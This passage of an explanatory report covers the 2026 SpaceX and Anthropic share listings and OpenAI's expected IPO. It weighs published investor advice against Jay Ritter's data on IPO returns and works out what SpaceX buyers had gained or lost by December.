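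Analysts outside the deal were more favourable to Anthropic than independent valuers had been to SpaceX. Dina reports that five of them rated the shares a buy, with an average price target of about $116, or 40% above the offer price. Morningstar had valued SpaceX at less than half its offer price. The Anthropic average excludes analysts who did not recommend buying, such as Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global, who gave neither a rating nor a target. Price targets are also forecasts of the share price, while Morningstar estimated what the business was worth.

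### Where OpenAI stands

OpenAI has filed a draft prospectus with the SEC but has not published it. The company disclosed the filing on 8 June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). On 4 November its president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). He also said that most of its revenue now came from businesses. In the week of Anthropic's debut, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

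Remarks to staff that reached the press also describe OpenAI's plans. In June Altman told employees to expect a listing "within the next year", according to The News International's *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report* (2026). In August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a staff meeting that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) attributes this to CNBC, which cited two people familiar with the meeting. A listing in the first half of 2027 would fit both statements.

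OpenAI's reasons for waiting are less certain. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported on 29 June that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. SpaceX's shares were then well above their offer price, so a poor reception for SpaceX can't have started the talk of delay. If SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation influenced OpenAI in June, it may have encouraged the company to ask for more. SpaceX's performance may have added to the caution later. CNBC reported that by August, OpenAI's investors had noticed the stock's uneven trading, along with stronger competition and a run of executive departures.

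OpenAI's finances are mostly a matter of press reports, because its accounts are still private.

| | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in March 2026 | $122 billion | Friar's remarks to staff |
| Valuation in August | $852 billion | Press report |
| New private funding under discussion in November | About $30 billion | Press report |
| Valuation in that funding round | Above $1.4 trillion | Press report |
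| Revenue, second quarter | Less than Anthropic's $11.6 billion | Press report |
| Losses, second quarter | Sharply higher | Press report |

The $1.4 trillion valuation would be at least 64% higher than August's, but a $30 billion investment at that price would buy only about 2% of the company. A purchase that small is weak evidence of the price the whole company would fetch, for the same reason that SpaceX's small float made its market capitalisation hard to interpret. Investors in talks in early November included the Japanese group SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX. According to Kitson, OpenAI wanted to finish the round before Anthropic listed.

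Friar said the March funding gave OpenAI flexibility over when to list. That is plausible, but by November OpenAI was seeking more money, partly to pay for data centres and partly in case the listing was delayed. It can probably afford to wait for a good time to list as long as private investors keep funding it.

### What OpenAI's sale would test

A share sale by OpenAI would show whether public investors will fund an AI developer with large and growing losses. SpaceX had Starlink's profits, and Anthropic was close to breaking even. OpenAI most resembles the company commentators had in mind in June, one that burns billions with no profit in sight, but its prospectus will first have to show whether that is still true.

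OpenAI would also have to sell to investors who had already paid about $180 billion for SpaceX and Anthropic shares in 2026. If it lists around June 2027, when Musk's lock-up ends, it may compete for buyers with SpaceX insiders selling their shares and with other new listings. The politics may also be harder because Democrats will control both houses of Congress in 2027. In October, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren warned Anthropic that its IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system.

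OpenAI will also be a more complicated company for buyers to judge than Anthropic. PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies, noted in June that Anthropic was a single corporate entity, while OpenAI had restructured around several.

If OpenAI lists in 2027 while its losses are still growing, strong demand would be better evidence that investors will fund AI companies than either sale in 2026. If it waits until it is nearly profitable, its IPO will largely repeat Anthropic's test. A further delay would be hard to interpret, because a company may put off its IPO if it fears investors will refuse its price or if private investors are offering a better one.

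## What investors were advised to do about trillion-dollar AI listings

Individuals bought about a fifth of SpaceX's offering in June, and Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of its own offering for them in November. Published advice recommended buying at the offer price, waiting, owning the shares only through an index fund, or staying away. Many of the people giving this advice had money at stake.

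Much of the advice drew on Jay Ritter's tables of returns on thousands of American IPOs since 1980. Advisers reached different conclusions from them, partly because an investor's return depends heavily on whether it is measured from the offer price or from the first day's close.

### Buying at the offer price

The strongest encouragement to buy came from those with a financial interest in the sale. Chad Anderson, whose firm had backed SpaceX for a decade, called it cheap at $2 trillion. Brokers such as Robinhood and SoFi stood to gain customers and trading. Reuters' *SpaceX debut draws a crowd* named both among the platforms offering shares at the IPO price.

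Investors have nonetheless earned more on average by buying at the offer price than by buying on the first day. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025) covers 9,181 IPOs from 1980 to 2023. Investors who paid the offer price earned an average of 36.5% over three years, while those who paid the first day's closing price earned 19.4%. The market returned 39.6% over the same periods. Among companies with yearly sales of at least $100 million, buyers at the offer price beat the market by 13.6 percentage points, while buyers at the first day's close trailed it by 2.8 points.

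The difference comes from the first day, when shares rose 18.9% on average. Someone who bought at that day's close paid about $119 for shares that had cost other investors $100. From then on, both had the same percentage gains or losses.

Small investors can't count on earning that average, because they tend to get the fewest shares in the best IPOs. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) warned in April that banks often offer individuals early access to deals that institutions don't want. Suppose an investor orders $10,000 of shares in each of two IPOs. One is popular and rises 30%, but the investor gets only $1,000 of it. The other falls 5%, and the investor gets the full $10,000. The two IPOs rose 12.5% on average, yet the investor's result is

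$1,000 × 30% − $10,000 × 5% = −$200.

SpaceX was an exception because small investors had an unusually good chance of buying its shares at the offer price. Ritter estimates that institutions get about 95% of a typical popular IPO, according to Moneywise's *Retail investors got at least one SpaceX IPO share* (2026).

### Waiting for a better price

Morningstar's Owens and colleagues advised investors to wait for a "better margin of safety", meaning a price far enough below their $63 estimate of value to leave room for error. Michael Field, Morningstar's chief equity strategist, said investors should "sit this one out" until the price was more attractive, according to IFA Magazine's *Why Morningstar is bearish on the SpaceX IPO*. Morningstar expected the shares released later to let long-term investors buy with less risk of overpaying, Oninvest reported. Morningstar sells investment research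 and runs indexes that funds pay to follow, so it had no obvious reason to discourage people from buying SpaceX.

Julius Baer, a Swiss private bank, likewise said that better opportunities often come once the hype fades and lock-ups expire. In Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026), private wealth manager Jordan Toy called SpaceX a phenomenal business and wanted to own it for clients, but not at about 96 times sales. Both manage other people's money for a living, and Toy's clients would benefit from a lower price.

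Waiting for lock-ups to end proved quite different from waiting for a low price. SpaceX's existing shareholders could start selling on 6 August. The table shows what $10,000 invested at several closing prices was worth on 4 December, when the shares closed at $132.01.

| Date of purchase | Price | Value on 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August, the day before the first release | $108.27 | $12,193 |
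| 31 August | $143.69 | $9,187 |
| 30 September | $150.86 | $8,750 |
| 30 October | $134.72 | $9,799 |

Of these four buyers, only the one who bought before any lock-up had ended made money. Those who waited until more shares could be sold paid more. This shows that the end of a lock-up is a poor signal to buy by itself, but it doesn't refute the advice, since most insiders' shares are still locked up.

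Morningstar's advice depends on price rather than dates, so the calculations above don't test it. Even the summer low of $104.83 was 66% above $63, so anyone who followed the advice strictly has still not bought.

### Holding SpaceX only through index funds

Vanguard, which earns fees from index funds, expected SpaceX to make up 1% or less of its funds at first. In guidance published two days before the debut, Vanguard (2026) said a core principle of indexing is to let "markets, not hype, settle the outcomes". Rodney Comegys, a chief investment officer at Vanguard, told Moneywise that index weights should reflect the shares investors can actually own. Hargreaves Lansdown, a British broker that sells funds and shares, also told customers that SpaceX would not dominate tracker funds.

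They were right that an index fund would limit the damage. In July, $10,000 in Vanguard's total-market fund included about $14 of SpaceX, so a saver would have lost $14 if SpaceX had become worthless. But the same sum in a Nasdaq-100 fund included about $121 of SpaceX, roughly twice what Hargreaves Lansdown had forecast, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 held none.

Vanguard's point about hype is less convincing. Index funds pay the market price even when hype has inflated it, so savers are protected only by the small size of the holding.

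The holding can also grow when the share price falls. If the number of tradable shares rose sevenfold while the price halved, those shares would be worth three and a half times as much as before, and SpaceX's weight would rise. This contradicts Vanguard's statement in July that a larger float would increase SpaceX's weight only if the price held steady or rose.

### Staying away

A columnist for Financial Mail (2026), a South African magazine, argued that "buying IPO hype is dangerous regardless of the underlying company". The columnist reasoned that companies choose to list when markets are hot and investors are likely to overpay, and that they make themselves look more attractive for the listing. The columnist accepted that SpaceX might still succeed and reward its investors in the long run.

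The argument about timing applies well to SpaceX, which chose both the price and the date of its listing. The columnist, unlike a bank or broker, had no obvious stake in whether readers bought.

In its guidance on high-risk investments, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warns savers more generally that a higher potential return comes with a higher risk of losing their money (cited in Young, 2026, *SpaceX slips below IPO price as UK investors' £271m bet turns sour*). This warning doesn't help them judge whether the possible return on a particular share is worth the risk.

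### How earlier IPOs did over three years

Ritter's results don't fully support the claim that IPOs are dangerous whatever the company. The table shows returns for the same 9,181 IPOs, measured from the first day's closing price. The last column shows the return minus the whole market's, in percentage points. Sales are in 2024 dollars.

| Companies | Number of IPOs | First-day gain | Return over three years | Compared with market |
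|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,181 | 18.9% | 19.4% | −20.2 |
| Sales below $100 million | 5,168 | 23.3% | 5.8% | −33.7 |
| Sales of $100 million or more | 4,013 | 13.4% | 36.9% | −2.8 |
| Sales of $1 billion or more | 835 | 9.6% | 32.2% | −1.8 |
| Unprofitable | 3,874 | 26.6% | −0.6% | −30.5 |
| Profitable | 5,307 | 13.3% | 34.0% | −12.7 |
| Unprofitable, sales above $100 million | 1,011 | 18.5% | 26.6% | −2.3 |
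| Profitable, sales above $100 million | 3,002 | 11.6% | 40.3% | −3.0 |

Small companies account for most of the poor record. Companies with sales of at least $100 million trailed the market by less than 1% a year, and SpaceX's sales are above that threshold.

Losses are a weaker warning than the overall returns suggest. Unprofitable companies did much worse overall, but nearly three-quarters of them had sales below $100 million. Among the larger companies, profitable and unprofitable ones trailed the market by about the same amount. This fits Ritter's comment to Fortune (2026) in January that sales predict success better than profits do. Profits still matter somewhat. Ritter also compares each IPO with an established company of similar size and valuation, and by that measure larger unprofitable companies trailed by 5.8 points while profitable ones led by 5.6.

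The averages also don't show how often investors lost money. Ritter tracked 3,876 IPOs between 1975 and 2020 by companies with sales of at least $100 million. Three years after the first close, investors who bought at that price had lost money on 47% of them and more than half their investment on about a quarter. A few very large gains made up for many of these losses.

Ritter finds that the group closest to SpaceX by type of business, 417 unprofitable technology companies with sales above $100 million, beat the market by 11.1 percentage points from the first close. But that group excludes listings from 1999 and 2000, the peak of the internet bubble. The 856 companies of all kinds that listed in those two years lost 53.1% on average over the next three years. Anyone who thinks the AI boom resembles that bubble has good reason to include them.

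### The warning about price

SpaceX sold its shares at about 94 times sales, and that high ratio is the clearest warning sign for investors. Ritter said in Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026) that companies listing at more than 40 times sales must get a lot right and generally disappoint. Schwab, a broker, did not pay Ritter for the interview, though he is a client. On the day SpaceX confirmed its price, Ritter told CNBC that "a great company doesn't necessarily mean it's a great stock", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX IPO ‘Will Blow Away’ Records Set by Visa and Alibaba* (2026).

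According to Currency, only 14 of 4,110 large companies have listed at more than 40 times sales, and 12 of the 14 then lagged. On average they trailed by 15.4% over three years. The result is consistent, but 14 companies is a tiny sample, and none was as expensive as SpaceX.

*The Summer of Mega-IPOs*, by the wealth management firm Carson Group, gives a much larger shortfall of 58.5 points for companies above 40 times sales. Its figure must cover a different set of companies, because they rose 93.6% on their first day, compared with 35.4% for the 14 that Currency describes. One table probably sorts companies by offer price and the other by first close. Sorting by the close would add companies whose shares had just risen sharply, many of them probably from the internet bubble. SpaceX was above 40 times sales at both prices.

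Currency also says every cheaper group beat the market, which can't be right if "the market" means all shares. Schwab's article reports that companies with sales of at least $100 million trailed the market by 3.2% on average, and 14 companies out of 4,110 are far too few to account for that shortfall. The claim would make sense if the comparison were with similar established companies, which the larger IPOs in Ritter's data beat by 2.7 points.

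This warning applies less clearly to Anthropic. Its revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $4.6 billion in all of 2025, so in the year to September it took in between $33 billion and $38 billion. At its offer price, that gives

$1,100 billion ÷ $38 billion ≈ 29 times sales

$1,100 billion ÷ $33 billion ≈ 33 times sales.

Anthropic was expensive, but it was below the level at which Ritter found much worse results. By this measure, Anthropic asked about a third as much as SpaceX, although Toy had predicted in July that Anthropic and OpenAI would ask prices as high as SpaceX's.

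### Whether averages apply to a trillion-dollar company

Nearly all the companies behind these averages were far smaller than SpaceX. The median company was worth $339 million at its first close, in 2025 dollars, according to Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026). SpaceX closed its first day at about $2.1 trillion, roughly 6,200 times the median and about a sixth of the combined first-day value of all 9,343 companies in Ritter's count from 1980 to 2025.

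A company of this size has much less room to produce the rare gains that raise average IPO returns. About 1.5% of the larger IPOs gained more than 500% in the three years after their first close. A 500% gain would value SpaceX at $12.6 trillion, or 18% of what all US shares were worth at the end of 2025. Ritter gave Schwab the example of Google, which grew from $28 billion at its first close in 2004 to more than $4 trillion. SpaceX was already worth about half of that $4 trillion on its first day of trading.

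Complete failure is probably less likely too, because SpaceX has a profitable satellite business and can borrow from large lenders. The averages from small companies therefore overstate the chances of both very large gains and total loss. The advantage of paying the offer price instead of a higher first-day price doesn't depend on a company's size.

### What buyers have gained or lost so far

Suppose four people each put $10,000 into SpaceX. One received shares in the IPO at $135, one paid $150 at the first trade, and one paid $161, about the first closing price. The fourth paid $211 on 16 June, between that day's high and its close. Ignoring fees and taxes, the first person's holding on 4 December was worth

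$10,000 ÷ $135 × $132.01 ≈ $9,779.

| Price paid | Value at the summer low of $104.83 | Value on 4 December at $132.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $135 | $7,765 | $9,779 |
| $150 | $6,989 | $8,801 |
| $161 | $6,511 | $8,199 |
| $211 | $4,968 | $6,256 |

The price would have to rise another 60% for the person who paid $211 to break even. Someone who got shares at $135 and sold them at the first close had $11,922, though selling so soon could have kept them out of later IPOs.

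Young reported that small investors in the UK had put £271 million into SpaceX's offering. Writing the day after the shares first fell below the $135 offer price, Young prematurely described the bet as having turned sour. At lunchtime on the day the article appeared, with the shares at $132.64, the investors were down about £4.7 million, but the shares closed above the offer price. If the investors all kept their shares, they were down about £61 million at the summer low and £6 million on 4 December, ignoring exchange-rate changes.

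Individuals worldwide received at most $17 billion of shares in the offering. On the same assumption, they were down as much as $3.8 billion at the summer low and about $0.4 billion on 4 December. These figures exclude people who bought on the exchange in June. Those buyers paid more, and any who kept their shares have lost a larger percentage of their money.

The results so far support the warnings against buying in the first days of trading, but they give little indication of which other choice was best. Buyers at the offer price had lost 2%, people who stayed away had lost nothing on SpaceX, and index fund savers had seen little effect. Investors who waited had gained or lost depending on the day they bought. A full comparison would also include what the money could have earned elsewhere, which may not have been much, since the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows in November.

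Six months is also too short to test predictions about three-year returns, and Ritter's three-year measure for SpaceX will not be complete until June 2029. The person who paid $135 a share had $10,277 on 3 December and $9,779 a day later, which turned a gain into a loss. According to Currency, IPOs trail companies of similar size by 5.8% in their first year and by 7.9% in their second.
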